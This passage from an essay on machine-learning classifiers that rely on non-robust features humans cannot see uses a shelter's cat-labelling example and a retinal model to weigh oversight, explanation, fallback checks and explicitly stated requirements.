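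A better defence, because it applies to many more tasks, is that people have to predict what the program will do and correct it when it is wrong. Suppose a volunteer in the two-signal example can see only the ears. The best classifier contradicts the ears on 4.8% of ordinary inputs and is right in 94% of those cases, so she should usually accept its answer. That share falls to 80% if attackers have altered one input in a hundred, and to 48% if they have altered one in twenty. She cannot tell from what she sees which of these answers are right. If the classifier used only the ears, she would know that something had broken as soon as it contradicted them.

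A program that explained its answers would not necessarily help her. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, we cannot expect an explanation of its answers to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that pointed to the tabby's whiskers would be easy to understand but would leave out much of what produced the label.

These are good reasons to want a classifier that uses visible features, but there are other ways to meet the same needs. The shelter could run both classifiers and ask a vet to scan the animal's microchip whenever the two disagreed. If the scan always gives the correct label, the shelter gets the right label for 99.5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacked ones. The vet would have to scan about one ordinary animal in twenty, and far more during an attack, but nobody would need to see the faint pattern. People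 could also learn to see signals they had been missing, as with the ophthalmologists.

### Stating the standard or assuming it

A shelter that wants a program its volunteers can follow may require one that uses only visible features. It then has to state that requirement, preferably before buying the program, and accept a loss of about four percentage points in ordinary accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues similarly say that engineers who want robust, easily interpreted models will have to build human preferences into training explicitly.

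Buda and colleagues describe a view in which a specification combines the demands of everyone involved, including end users, owners and policy makers, and a program is correct when it satisfies them together. The volunteers' wish to follow the program's reasons could be one of these demands. But the people who build or choose the program have to know about it, and it may conflict with someone else's demand for accuracy.

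The defender's charge is fair against people who never made that requirement and still call a correct label a failure. Their assumptions can be tested by asking whether they would withdraw the complaint if the faint pattern proved stable, hard to manipulate and open to checking by other means. If they would, their complaint is about those properties rather than human sight. If they would not, they are calling correct answers failures only because people cannot see the features behind them. On that view, the retinal model's correct answers would have started to become successes when 26 ophthalmologists finished their training, even though the model's weights had not changed.

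A hospital could require by contract that a retinal model use only features its doctors can learn to recognise. Using any other feature would then breach the contract, even when the model's answers were right. Without that clause, the hospital could still refuse a model because its accuracy falls to 69% in patients with damage at the fovea, whether or not doctors can see the features it uses.
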